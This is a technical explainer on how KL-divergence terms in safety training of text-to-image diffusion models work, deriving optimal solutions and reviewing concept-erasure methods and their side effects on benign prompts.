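# Side effects of KL-regularised safety training in diffusion models

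## How diffusion models are trained to avoid unsafe images, and where KL enters

Text-to-image diffusion models are neural networks that turn a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Stable Diffusion, Imagen and DALL-E 2 are well-known early examples. Their developers trained them on very large collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the web. These collections contain explicit and violent material, which the models can reproduce. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) points out that this sometimes happens even when the prompt does not ask for such material.

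Safety training is a further round of training that aims to change the model's weights so that prompts for unsafe content, such as nudity or gore, no longer produce such images. Many versions include a term based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Some methods use this term to keep the retrained model close to a frozen copy of the original, called the reference model. Others use it to bring the output for an unsafe prompt closer to the output for a safe one.

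Safety training may cause failures of its own. A retrained model may refuse harmless prompts or draw them wrongly, lose concepts that resemble the forbidden one, produce less varied pictures, or return to its old behaviour once somebody trains it on something else. Even if safety training has these side effects, the KL term may not be their cause, and it may prevent worse ones.

### From noise to a picture

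The standard training method comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020). Training adds Gaussian noise to a real picture $x_0$ over $T$ steps (1,000 in the paper's experiments) until the last version, $x_T$, is practically pure noise. The network receives a noisy version $x_t$ and its step number $t$, and has to predict the added noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction.

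To generate a picture, the sampler draws pure noise and runs the steps backwards:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - k_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad k_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the amount of noise that the schedule adds at step $t$, $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the $\alpha$'s up to $t$. The network's noise prediction is $\epsilon_\theta$, $c$ is the prompt (which the 2020 model did not take), and $z$ is fresh random noise. Each step subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds a little new noise. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture and decompresses it at the end, which saves computation and does not affect the argument.

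The starting noise and the added noise are both random, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. A prompt therefore defines a probability distribution over pictures, $p_\theta(x_0\mid c)$. For "a dog in a park", nearly all the probability lies on pictures of dogs in parks, spread over breeds, poses and weather. Safety depends on how much probability lies on unsafe pictures. Side effects are also changes in the distribution, which for a harmless prompt may move or shrink to a few near-identical pictures. Each denoising step also defines a distribution, a Gaussian whose mean is the first part of the formula and whose variance is $\sigma_t^2$.

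### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is zero when they agree and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its value. Reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{new}}\|p_{\text{ref}})$, averages over the new model's samples, while forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}}\|p_{\text{new}})$, averages over the reference's samples.

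Suppose there are only two outcomes, safe and unsafe, and that for some prompt the reference model gives an unsafe picture half the time. With natural logarithms, safety training then costs this much:

| Unsafe share after training | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0% | 0.69 | infinite |

In the 1% row, reverse KL is $0.99\log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01\log(0.01/0.5)$, or about 0.64. Removing all the unsafe pictures raises reverse KL to only $\log 2$, while forward KL grows without limit as their share goes to zero.

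The asymmetry reverses for content that the reference never produced. Suppose the new model outputs a plain grey square 1% of the time, which the reference never does, and otherwise behaves as before. Forward KL is then about 0.01 and reverse KL is infinite. (Real diffusion models give every picture some tiny probability, so in practice reverse KL is very large rather than infinite.) A reverse-KL term therefore penalises dropping old content lightly and adding new content heavily. In theory, this favours a model that produces an ordinary safe picture over one that produces a blank image.

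Forward and reverse KL also differ in what they require for training. *Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Khalafi, Ribeiro and Ding, 2026) uses both to make a model forget unwanted material. Its forward version needs only sample images of that material, whereas its reverse version needs a diffusion model that generates it.

### Why KL turns into a squared error

The sum above can't be computed in practice because it runs over all possible pictures. Training code instead writes the KL terms as squared differences between noise predictions, a form that can be derived in a few lines.

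Take one denoising step from the same noisy picture $x_t$ in two models. Each gives a Gaussian, with means $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and the same fixed variance $\sigma_t^2$. For a point $x$ from the first Gaussian, the log-ratio of the two densities is

$$\frac{\|x-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2-\|x-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

On average $\|x-\mu_\theta\|^2$ equals $d\sigma_t^2$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\|x-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ equals $d\sigma_t^2+\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2$. The $d\sigma_t^2$ cancels, which leaves $\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2/2\sigma_t^2$. *An overview of diffusion models for generative artificial intelligence* (2024) has the same result as a lemma. The sampling formula then gives both means as the same multiple of $x_t$ minus a multiple of the predicted noise. The $x_t$ parts cancel as well, and

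$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\beta_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2.$$

The factor in front is the one Ho and colleagues derived for the original training loss. *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reduction for two prompts in one model, writing the KL divergence between their image distributions as an average squared difference between the model's noise predictions for them.

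The single-step formula is symmetric, so reverse and forward KL are equal at any given noisy image. They differ only in that reverse KL averages over noisy images produced while sampling from the new model, while forward KL averages over those produced while sampling from the reference model.

With the noise schedule of the 2020 paper and $\sigma_t^2=\beta_t$, the factor that multiplies the distance between the two noise predictions is about 0.01 at the noisiest step and 0.5 at the cleanest. Implementers tend to drop this factor. According to *DLPO* (2024), which applies these methods to speech, the code of a widely used image method computes its KL term as the distance alone. Compared with true KL, this penalises late changes to fine detail relatively less and early changes, made when the layout forms, relatively more.

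In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion by reinforcement learning. They wanted to penalise the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models' distributions over finished pictures, but could not compute it because the probability of a finished picture is an integral over all the noisy paths that lead to it. They proved that the sum of the single-step divergences is an upper bound and penalised that sum instead. The bound can be loose, so a model could be penalised for reaching the same pictures as the original by different paths, even though no user could tell the two models apart.

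### A penalty and a matching objective

When people speak of KL-regularised training they usually mean a penalty. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, give the standard form:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\rho,\;x\sim p_\theta(x\mid c)}\big[r(c,x)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\rho}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\big)\Big]$$

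The reward $r$ scores a picture given its prompt. For safety, it might be low whenever a nudity detector fires. The constant $\beta$ (unrelated to the noise amounts $\beta_t$) sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. The best achievable model under this objective is the reference model with the probabilities of its pictures reweighted by reward.

The KL penalty is meant to prevent side effects. Fan and colleagues added it to DPOK because a model trained only to maximise reward may overfit to that reward and lose the original model's skill. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (2026) gives the usual reasons for the term, which are that it stabilises training, prevents mode collapse (the shrinking of a distribution to a few outputs) and preserves what the original model learned. Neither explanation is specific to safety, and DPOK's reward came from human judgements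 of how well images match their prompts.

The KL penalty is averaged over $\rho$, the prompts in the training set. If the trainers collect only unsafe prompts, the penalty measures drift only on those. It can then limit drift on harmless prompts such as "a dog in a park" only indirectly, because the model uses the same weights for both.

KL matching is a different thing with a similar name. The classic case is the work of Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They wanted Stable Diffusion to stop drawing particular characters, the styles of particular artists, and pictures it had memorised from its training data. For each target concept the user picks an anchor, a broader concept whose pictures are to take the target's place: "cat" for Grumpy Cat, "painting" for Van Gogh. Training then minimises

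$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{ref}}(x_{0\ldots T}\mid c)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_{0\ldots T}\mid c^*)\big),$$

where $c$ is a prompt with the anchor, $c^*$ is the same prompt with the target in its place, and $x_{0\ldots T}$ is the whole path from noise to picture. This is forward KL, and by the reduction above it becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[w_t\,\big\|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c^*,t)\big\|^2\Big],$$

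with $w_t$ a weight for each step. The network learns to predict for "a cute little Grumpy Cat" the noise that the old network predicted for "a cute little cat".

ChatGPT wrote 200 prompts containing the word "cat", the original model generated 1,000 pictures from them, and a script replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the captions. About five minutes of training were enough for one concept. To save memory, Kumari and colleagues did not keep a frozen copy of the original model, so the final objective has no fixed reference, even though it was derived from a KL divergence. Instead, they used the trained model's own prediction for the anchor prompt as the target, with the gradient switched off, and assumed that its predictions for cats would hardly change during training. For some concepts, they added the ordinary diffusion loss on anchor pictures to prevent the anchor predictions from changing.

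A larger weight on the KL term makes the model change less if the term is a penalty, but more if it is a matching term. We therefore learn very little from a finding that "the KL term" damaged a model unless we know which kind of term it was.

The matching objective worked well for its time, cutting the average share of copies from 60.1% to 0.3% on eight prompts that used to return near-copies of training pictures. An alternative that maximised the training loss on the target, with no anchor, drifted towards noise and harmed neighbouring concepts more. Kumari and colleagues also tried an approximation to reverse KL, which amounts to training on pictures of the target instead of the anchor. This worked slightly better on artistic styles and worse on characters.

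They also reported that after Van Gogh's style was removed, the model still generated *The Starry Night* when a prompt gave the painting's title, and its images in Monet's style were sometimes worse than before. Anyone with the weights could also retrain the model to produce the removed concept. These problems were all documented in 2023, in a method with a KL objective but no KL penalty.

Many later erasure methods kept the same loss. Novello, Fontana and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence*, observe that the squared error in most of them is implicitly a KL divergence between two Gaussians, and that the methods differ mainly in their anchor, which can be an empty prompt, a broader category, or something close to or far from the target. Researchers don't agree on which anchor is best. Close anchors keep the picture relevant to the prompt,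 but the erased concept seems to return more easily after further training. Distant anchors make the erasure more durable, but the pictures have little to do with the prompt.

### Refusals, substitutes and filters

Lamba and colleagues write that a safe model should "refuse or alter" prompts for disallowed content. Refusal means returning no image, a blank one, or a message, while safe substitution means returning an ordinary picture without the unsafe part. In one of the 2023 experiments, the target was "kids with guns" and the anchor was "kids", and the retrained model produced pictures of children without guns when given the full prompt.

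A language model can refuse a request by writing a sentence, but a diffusion model's sampler always produces an image, so any refusal trained into the weights has to be an image too, such as a black square. Most refusals that users see come from filters outside the weights. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) describes the common designs, which either check the prompt before generation or classify the finished image. Stable Diffusion ships with a filter of the second kind, which, according to Novello and colleagues, removes any image too close to one of 17 preset nudity concepts. Such a filter can block a harmless image, but it cannot make the model worse at drawing ordinary subjects such as dogs, and anyone running the code can delete it. When a commercial service refuses an innocent request, the refusal alone is not enough to tell whether a filter or the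 weights produced it.

Some methods steer the denoising as it happens, without changing the model's weights. Han and Lee train a small separate network that checks the partly denoised image and, when it detects unsafe content, suppresses the part of the noise prediction where the prompt and an unsafe concept align. They also penalise the squared distance from the path the model would otherwise have taken, which works much like a KL penalty. Steering has side effects too, so they can arise without safety training or a KL term. Choi and colleagues note that the simplest form, subtracting an unwanted concept at constant strength, distorts harmless details even in images where the concept is absent.

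### Two common scores

Most papers measure a safety method's side effects with two automatic scores. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance; lower is better) runs two sets of images through an image-recognition network, summarises each set by the mean and covariance of the network's internal features, and reports the distance between the summaries. CLIPScore (higher is better) uses CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space, to measure how close an image is to its prompt.

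FID and CLIPScore are both coarse measures. FID describes a whole set of images and ignores which prompt each came from. CLIPScore takes the prompt into account, but may hardly change if an image shows two apples instead of three. Kumari and colleagues measured an average FID of 16.99 for their edited models on everyday captions, against 16.35 for the original. The difference was negligible despite the damaged Monets, because everyday captions don't include requests for Monets. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports more generally that models that look unharmed on FID and CLIPScore lose a good deal of accuracy on object counts, attributes and relationships when tested on these directly.

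### The concern as four claims

No single paper states the whole concern, which combines several lines of work, some of them on language models. *TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, listing three ways that removing a concept goes wrong: incomplete erasure, damage to neighbouring concepts and loss of variety. But it attributes the damage to direct suppression of the concept and the loss of variety to reward maximisation. It uses KL as the remedy, choosing the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the original among all those that sufficiently suppress the concept. The concern can be stated as four testable claims.

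A model penalised for moving away from a reference that generates unsafe images may keep generating some itself. This can be tested by varying $\beta$ with everything else fixed; unsafe output should rise as $\beta$ increases. The closest evidence from language models is in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025), where the methods that best withstood one kind of attack had also moved furthest, in KL, from the unsafe original. This is a correlation across methods, and it was measured on malicious queries, where the training is meant to change the model's behaviour a lot. It is not a reason to drop a penalty on harmless prompts.

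The KL penalty can fail to protect benign prompts. A test for this compares training with and without the penalty at an equal level of safety, and looks for damage close to the forbidden concept, where George and colleagues expect it to be worst and where averages hide it most. A toy example from Khalafi and colleagues shows how the penalty can fail. They took a distribution with three clusters and looked for the closest distribution, in reverse KL, that also kept a set distance from one of the clusters. The solution moved the other two clusters out of place. The distance requirement caused this shift, and the closeness term did not prevent it.

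The safety signal spreads to harmless prompts. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, attribute needless refusals in language models to harmless wording in the harmful training queries, which the model learns to refuse along with the harmful content. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) likewise finds that refusals of toxic prompts and of prompts that only look toxic rise together during training. The rise is not inevitable, since over-refusal fell with longer training in the 2025 study just mentioned. If this also holds for images, harmless prompts that share words or visual features with unsafe ones will suffer first. The same spread could occur in a model trained without any KL term.

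The resulting safety is fragile. *SPQR* (2025) describes an "unintentional attacker", someone who fine-tunes a safety-trained image model on only harmless data and weakens or reverses its safety without meaning to. This happens across several methods and datasets. Showing that KL is to blame would also require evidence that models held close to their reference lose their safety sooner than models that were free to move away from it.

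## What the mathematics predicts

Training under a KL penalty has an exact optimal solution, which takes a few lines of algebra to derive. The solution is relevant to the first two of the four claims, which concern how many unsafe pictures a penalised model keeps and what happens to the benign ones. It describes an ideal model that can give any picture any probability. Real networks only approximate this ideal, and some side effects come from the approximation.

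### The best model under a reverse-KL penalty

Take a single prompt, and let $U(x)$ be a detector's unsafety score for picture $x$. Set the reward to $-U(x)$, so that worse pictures earn less. The objective for this prompt is then

$$-\sum_x p(x)\,U(x)\;-\;\beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

Write $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$, so that $\lambda$ grows as the penalty weakens. Taking out a factor of $-\beta$ merges the two sums:

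$$-\beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{-\lambda U(x)}}.$$

The values in the denominator don't add up to one, so they aren't yet a probability distribution. Let $Z$ be their sum and define

$$p^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{-\lambda U(x)}}{Z}.$$

The objective becomes $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)+\beta\log Z$. The second term does not depend on $p$, and the first is largest only when $p=p^*$, so $p^*$ is the only optimal solution. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity for reinforcement learning in general and calls the solution an exponential tilt of the reference.

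Safety training multiplies the old probability of each picture by $e^{-\lambda U}$ and then rescales the results to add up to one. Two pictures with the same score $U$ therefore keep their old probability ratio. If the reference model drew twice as many spaniels as poodles and the detector scores both at zero, the ideal retrained model also draws twice as many.

No picture's probability falls to zero, because the factor is never zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this for a finite set of outcomes and presents it as protection against mode collapse. In safety training, it also means that some unsafe pictures always remain possible.

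The rescaling happens separately for each prompt, so if every picture for a prompt has the same score, the factor cancels and nothing changes. An innocent prompt whose pictures all trigger the detector equally would be unaffected, and so would an explicit prompt whose pictures are all equally unsafe.

### A worked example

Suppose that for some prompt the reference model generates an unsafe picture 40% of the time, a benign picture almost 60% of the time, and a blank image one time in a million. The detector scores unsafe pictures 1 and everything else 0, and $\lambda=3$.

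Before rescaling, the unsafe share shrinks from 0.4 to $0.4\times e^{-3}$, or about 0.02, and the benign share stays at 0.6. Dividing by the new total of 0.62 gives 3.2% unsafe pictures, 96.8% benign ones, and 1.6 blanks in a million. The table compares this optimum with other things a model might do. All losses are in units of $\beta$, and the KL divergences are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

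| Behaviour on this prompt | Unsafe pictures | Cost of unsafety | KL cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, unchanged | 40% | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Tilted optimum | 3.2% | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| No unsafe pictures, benign ones in their old proportions | 0% | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Always a blank image | 0% | 0 | 13.8 | 13.8 |

Replacing every unsafe picture with an ordinary safe one gives a reverse KL divergence of $\log(1/0.6)$, or 0.51 nats. Always returning a blank gives $\log(10^6)$, or 13.8 nats, about 27 times as much. The one-in-a-million probability of a blank is invented, but the divergence depends only on its logarithm, so at one in a thousand it would still be 6.9 nats. A reverse-KL penalty therefore favours safe substitution over refusal by a wide margin on a prompt with a fair share of benign pictures.

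Reward could overcome this, but it would have to favour blanks specifically. *SAGE* (2026), which studies reasoning in language models, points out that under reverse KL a rare output gains from reward only in proportion to its initial probability. For blanks to make up 90% of the output, their odds must rise from one in a million to nine to one, which takes a reward advantage of $\beta\log(9\times10^6)$, or about $16\beta$. A plain safety reward gives blanks no advantage over ordinary safe pictures, because both score zero. If a retrained model returns black squares, the likelier causes are a reward for blanks, a blank anchor, a filter outside the weights, or training that never got near its optimum.

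The example is favourable to the penalty because 60% of the reference model's pictures were already benign. For a more explicit prompt with 99% unsafe pictures, $\lambda=3$ still leaves 83% of them unsafe. Getting down to 1% takes a $\lambda$ of about 9.2, which requires cutting the penalty weight to a third or tripling the reward. These figures illustrate the first claim and show that the effect is worst on prompts for which the reference model produces the most unsafe pictures.

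A forward-KL penalty has a different optimum, which *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives for language models. Each outcome has probability $\beta p_{\text{ref}}(x)/(C-r(x))$, where $r(x)$ is the reward and $C$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example, 10.9% of the pictures stay unsafe instead of 3.2%, and getting down to 3.2% takes a $\lambda$ of nearly 12. Unsafe pictures are therefore harder to remove with a forward-KL penalty, as the previous section suggested.

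Forward and reverse KL are more closely matched for blank outputs. Under forward KL, the initial rarity of blanks hardly matters, and a reward advantage of $10\beta$ over everything else brings them to 90% of outputs. Bringing them to 99% takes an advantage of $100\beta$, compared with about $18\beta$ under reverse KL. *All Work And No Play* derives the formula to show that forward KL does not guarantee variety, since a finite reward gap can concentrate nearly all the probability on one outcome.

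### TILDE, a method that aims at this optimum

George and colleagues built TILDE, their concept-erasure method, around the tilted distribution. They limit how strongly the pictures may show the unwanted concept on average. The distribution closest to the original within that limit is again $p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-\lambda U}/Z$, with one $\lambda$ for all prompts. (They call this multiplier $\beta$, which is the reciprocal of the $\beta$ used here.) The method needs no anchor, because the probability taken from the unwanted pictures goes to the others in proportion to the probability they already had.

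The detector is CLIP. For Pikachu, it measures how similar a picture is to phrases such as "a photo of Pikachu" and averages the results into a score $s$. The penalty is zero below a threshold $\tau$. Above it, the penalty rises smoothly from zero in proportion to $e^{10(s-\tau)}-1$. George and colleagues recommend setting $\tau$ at the 90th to 95th percentile of the scores of benign pictures, so 5 to 10% of benign pictures still receive a penalty, usually a small one.

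The target is hard to train towards because the tilt applies to finished pictures, while the network works on noisy ones. The right correction for a noisy picture depends on how much acceptable material the sampler can still reach from it. TILDE estimates this from the network's current guess at the finished picture. It then trains the change in each denoising step to point towards higher values of the estimate, while a small second network learns to correct the estimate's errors. When the guess scores below the threshold, the detector contributes nothing to the correction. Training changes only a small set of added weights, called LoRA adapters, and takes three to five hours per concept on one A100 processor.

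George and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 20 unseen prompts per concept and eight pictures per prompt. They used a vision-language model to check whether the relevant concept was visible in each picture. Each table cell gives, in order, the share of pictures without the unwanted concept, the accuracy on related prompts, and the accuracy on general prompts. The original model's accuracy was 0.89. The comparison method is Kumari and colleagues' anchor matching.

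| Removed concepts | TILDE | Anchor matching |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.97 / 0.72 / 0.86 | 0.61 / 0.91 / 0.90 |
| Characters | 0.99 / 0.64 / 0.87 | 0.97 / 0.59 / 0.87 |
| Styles | 0.88 / 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.86 / 0.72 / 0.87 |

For characters and styles, TILDE removed about as much as anchor matching and preserved related concepts slightly better. For objects, it removed far more but also did more damage. General prompts were almost unaffected, while accuracy on related prompts was well below 0.89 in every category. Some of that gap may come from related prompts that the original model also handled poorly, but the pattern fits the expectation that damage concentrates near the removed concept. These averages cover concepts such as apples, footballers and painters, and may not apply to nudity or gore, because unsafe content is less clearly defined than a character such as Pikachu.

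The distances between distributions give mixed results. FADE is the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences between the edited model and a model that never saw the concept in fine-tuning, so it rises when variety disappears. TILDE had the lowest average FADE of the eleven methods compared, 130 against 152 for anchor matching, but its FID was worse, at 9.6 against 7.3. George and colleagues could compute FADE for only three painting styles, because each style requires a separately trained comparison model.

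Their most useful experiment on variety compared the tilted target with plain reward maximisation, using the same Pikachu detector and type of adapter. Both removed Pikachu almost completely, with scores of 0.99 and 0.98, but on general prompts the tilted version scored 0.88 and the reward maximiser 0.33.

In the worked example without a KL term, every distribution that avoids unsafe pictures earns the same reward, whether it produces the usual mix of benign pictures, one picture repeatedly, or only blanks. Even a very small KL penalty makes the usual mix the best of these. Without the penalty, if the detector gives benign pictures slightly different scores, maximising reward leads to producing only the lowest-scoring one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to maximising expected reward. According to the paper,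 the KL term only counteracts that pressure and needs careful tuning to succeed.

The Pikachu experiment is therefore evidence that staying close to the reference model prevents a worse side effect, but it does not isolate the effect of the KL term, because the training algorithm changed along with the goal. The score is also only an indirect measure of variety, because it records whether the requested subject appears in the picture.

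### How far any method has to move

*SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) proves a limit that applies to every safety method, whether or not it uses KL. The paper's own method rewrites risky prompts without changing the image model. The limit uses the total-variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of pictures. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

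Let the unsafety score $U$ lie between 0 and 1, and let $A_t$ be the set of pictures that score at least $t$. The average score under a distribution $p$ is the area under the curve of $p(A_t)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[U]=\int_0^1 p(A_t)\,dt.$$

For each $t$, the difference $p_{\text{ref}}(A_t)-p_{\text{new}}(A_t)$ is at most the total-variation distance, by definition. Integrating over $t$ from 0 to 1 gives

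$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[U]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[U]-\mathrm{TV}(p_{\text{new}},p_{\text{ref}}).$$

On any prompt, average unsafety can fall by no more than the distance the model moves from the reference. If the reference's average unsafety on a prompt is 0.40 and the target is 0.05, any method that meets the target has to move the model at least 0.35 on that prompt. If the reference already meets the target on a prompt such as "a dog in a park", the bound requires no movement there, so any damage to that prompt's images comes from the training method rather than the safety target.

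The "unsafety" $U$ is whatever the detector reports, so it includes false positives. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 30% of the pictures generated from a harmless prompt about breastfeeding. If a developer requires a flagged share below 5% for every prompt, that requirement forces a movement of at least 0.25 on this prompt, whatever the training objective.

The tilted optimum in the worked example meets the bound exactly: it cuts the unsafe share by 0.368 and moves a total variation distance of 0.368. A model that always returns a blank cuts the unsafe share by 0.40 but moves a distance of almost 1. A model that replaced the unsafe 40% of its pictures with a single harmless picture would move a distance of 0.40, the same as if it had replaced them with the usual benign mix. But if that single picture previously had a probability of one in a million, the reverse KL would be about 5.2 nats,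 compared with 0.51 for the benign mix. The KL penalty therefore discourages a loss of variety that the bound alone permits.

By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total-variation distance. If a model's KL divergence from the reference is at most 0.02 nats on some prompt, its unsafety there can therefore be at most 0.10 lower than the reference's. A tight enough limit on KL prevents a large safety gain on the prompts that need it.

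Lee and colleagues also looked for the trade-off in practice. For several safety methods and three versions of Stable Diffusion, they plotted the share of inappropriate images against how far each method had moved the images for ordinary captions, as measured by FID. Safer methods had generally moved them further. Lee and colleagues consider this trend consistent with their theorem, though they note that FID is only a proxy for total variation. But the trend goes beyond the theorem, which requires movement on risky prompts and none on ordinary captions. The plot suggests that existing methods tend not to confine their changes to risky prompts.

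The bound also does not ensure that a suitable substitute exists. Lee and colleagues accept that when the unsafe content is inseparable from what the prompt asks for, keeping the prompt's meaning may conflict with meeting the target.

### Pushing a model away from a concept

Khalafi and colleagues start from samples or models of the unwanted material rather than a detector. Let $p_u$ be the distribution of pictures to forget. They look for the distribution closest to the reference that also stays away from $p_u$, and solve the problem exactly for different definitions of "closest" and "away". Each solution is given up to rescaling, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the requirement to stay away from $p_u$.

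| Version | Closeness to the reference | Requirement | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\parallel p_{\text{ref}})$ | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\parallel p_u)\ge b$ | $p_{\text{ref}}^{1/(1-\lambda)}\,/\,p_u^{\lambda/(1-\lambda)}$ |
| Forward KL | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}}\parallel p)$ | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_u\parallel p)\ge b$ | $p_{\text{ref}}-\lambda p_u$ |
| Likelihood | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\parallel p_{\text{ref}})$ | $\mathbb{E}_p[p_u]\le\epsilon$ | $p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-\lambda p_u}$ |

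The likelihood solution is again the exponential tilt, with the density of the unwanted material as the unsafety score. The forward-KL solution subtracts the unwanted density, and $\lambda$ must be small enough that no probability becomes negative. The reverse-KL solution divides by the unwanted density, and this division displaced the two retained clusters in the previous section's three-cluster example.

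A one-dimensional version shows why. Let the cluster to be forgotten be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $s^2$, and let a retained cluster have mean $m$ and the same variance. Near the retained cluster, and up to a constant, the logarithm of the reverse-KL solution is

$$-\frac{(x-m)^2-\lambda x^2}{2s^2(1-\lambda)}\;=\;-\frac{1}{2s^2}\Big(x-\frac{m}{1-\lambda}\Big)^2+\text{constant}.$$

This is a Gaussian of the same width with its centre at $m/(1-\lambda)$ instead of $m$. With $\lambda=0.2$, a cluster at 5 moves to 6.25. This happens because the density of a Gaussian falls so fast that, far from its centre, dividing by it strongly favours points even further away. The other two solutions don't have this problem because $p_u$ is practically zero at the retained cluster, so subtracting $\lambda p_u$ changes almost nothing and the factor $e^{-\lambda p_u}$ is practically 1.

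The KL term that causes the displacement rewards distance from the unwanted concept, rather than penalising departure from the reference or matching an anchor. Moving retained material further outwards always increases that reward. However, the toy example does not describe real image space. In the formula, a cluster twice as far away moves twice as far, whereas experiments on image models usually find the worst damage close to the removed concept.

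The likelihood version suppresses the unwanted cluster most where it is densest, so strong suppression empties the centre but leaves some of the edge. In safety training, this would remove typical unsafe pictures more thoroughly than unusual ones.

Khalafi and colleagues then tried the likelihood version on a text-to-image model. To generate cowboys without horses, they used the model's distribution for "cowboy" as the reference and its distribution for "horse" as the one to forget. The baseline was a well-known concept-erasing method from 2023 whose target has the same form as the reverse-KL solution. Both methods removed the horses, but at the same remaining likelihood of horses, the likelihood-constrained model stayed closer to the original cowboys in KL divergence and in KID, a metric similar to FID.

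This result agrees with the theory but is only weak support for it. The experiment used one pair of concepts and a distilled, much smaller version of Stable Diffusion. Khalafi and colleagues also report that training with the likelihood constraint sometimes diverged, and that their plots include only the runs that converged. The comparison therefore measures how well the method performs when training converges, but not how often it converges.

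For any limit on unwanted material, there is a matching weight $\lambda$ that gives the same optimum, so in theory a developer can set either one. In practice, the weight is a poor guide to how much unwanted material remains. In the worked example, the same weight left 3.2% unsafe pictures on one prompt and 83% on another. When there are several concepts to remove, equal weights erase the easy ones thoroughly and the hard ones poorly. Khalafi and colleagues found that setting limits instead achieved the same removal while staying closer to the original model.

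### From the ideal distribution to a trained network

All these solutions assume that training can reach them. Khalafi and colleagues expect a network to come close to the solution when the target is a small change to the original, retained and unwanted material are well separated, and the network is flexible enough. They expect a large gap when the limits are strict, the concepts overlap, the target needs a sharp drop in probability between similar pictures, or training changes only a low-rank adapter. Signs of a large gap would be limits the model keeps violating or a steep loss of quality on retained material.

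These expectations come from reasoning rather than measurement, but most of the unfavourable conditions are common in safety training. Images of nudity overlap with images of swimwear, medicine and classical art. Developers want very low rates of unsafe output. They often use adapters to save computation, and both TILDE and the cowboy experiment used them. George and colleagues say they have no proof that a low training loss brings TILDE to its target distribution.

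Shared weights are the main reason why harmless prompts can change. In the ideal solution, each prompt has its own distribution, and changing one leaves the others alone. In a network, a training step on an unsafe prompt changes the weights by $\Delta\theta$, which changes the noise prediction for a harmless prompt $c'$ by about $J(c')\,\Delta\theta$, where $J(c')$ holds the derivatives of that prediction with respect to the weights. The resulting KL divergence on the harmless prompt is proportional to the square of this change. It is zero only if the prediction for $c'$ does not depend on the weights in the direction of the step, which is least likely for prompts that the network processes in a similar way to the unsafe one. The theory of optimal distributions does not determine how large these changes are, because they depend on the architecture and on what the network learned before.

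A KL penalty measures changes in the model's outputs only on the training prompts, so adding harmless prompts to the training set helps limit side effects. But the penalty is an average over those prompts. If one prompt in a thousand concerns breastfeeding and the model's pictures for it drift by 5 nats, a very large change, the average rises by only 0.005 nats. A modest gain in reward on other prompts easily outweighs that increase.

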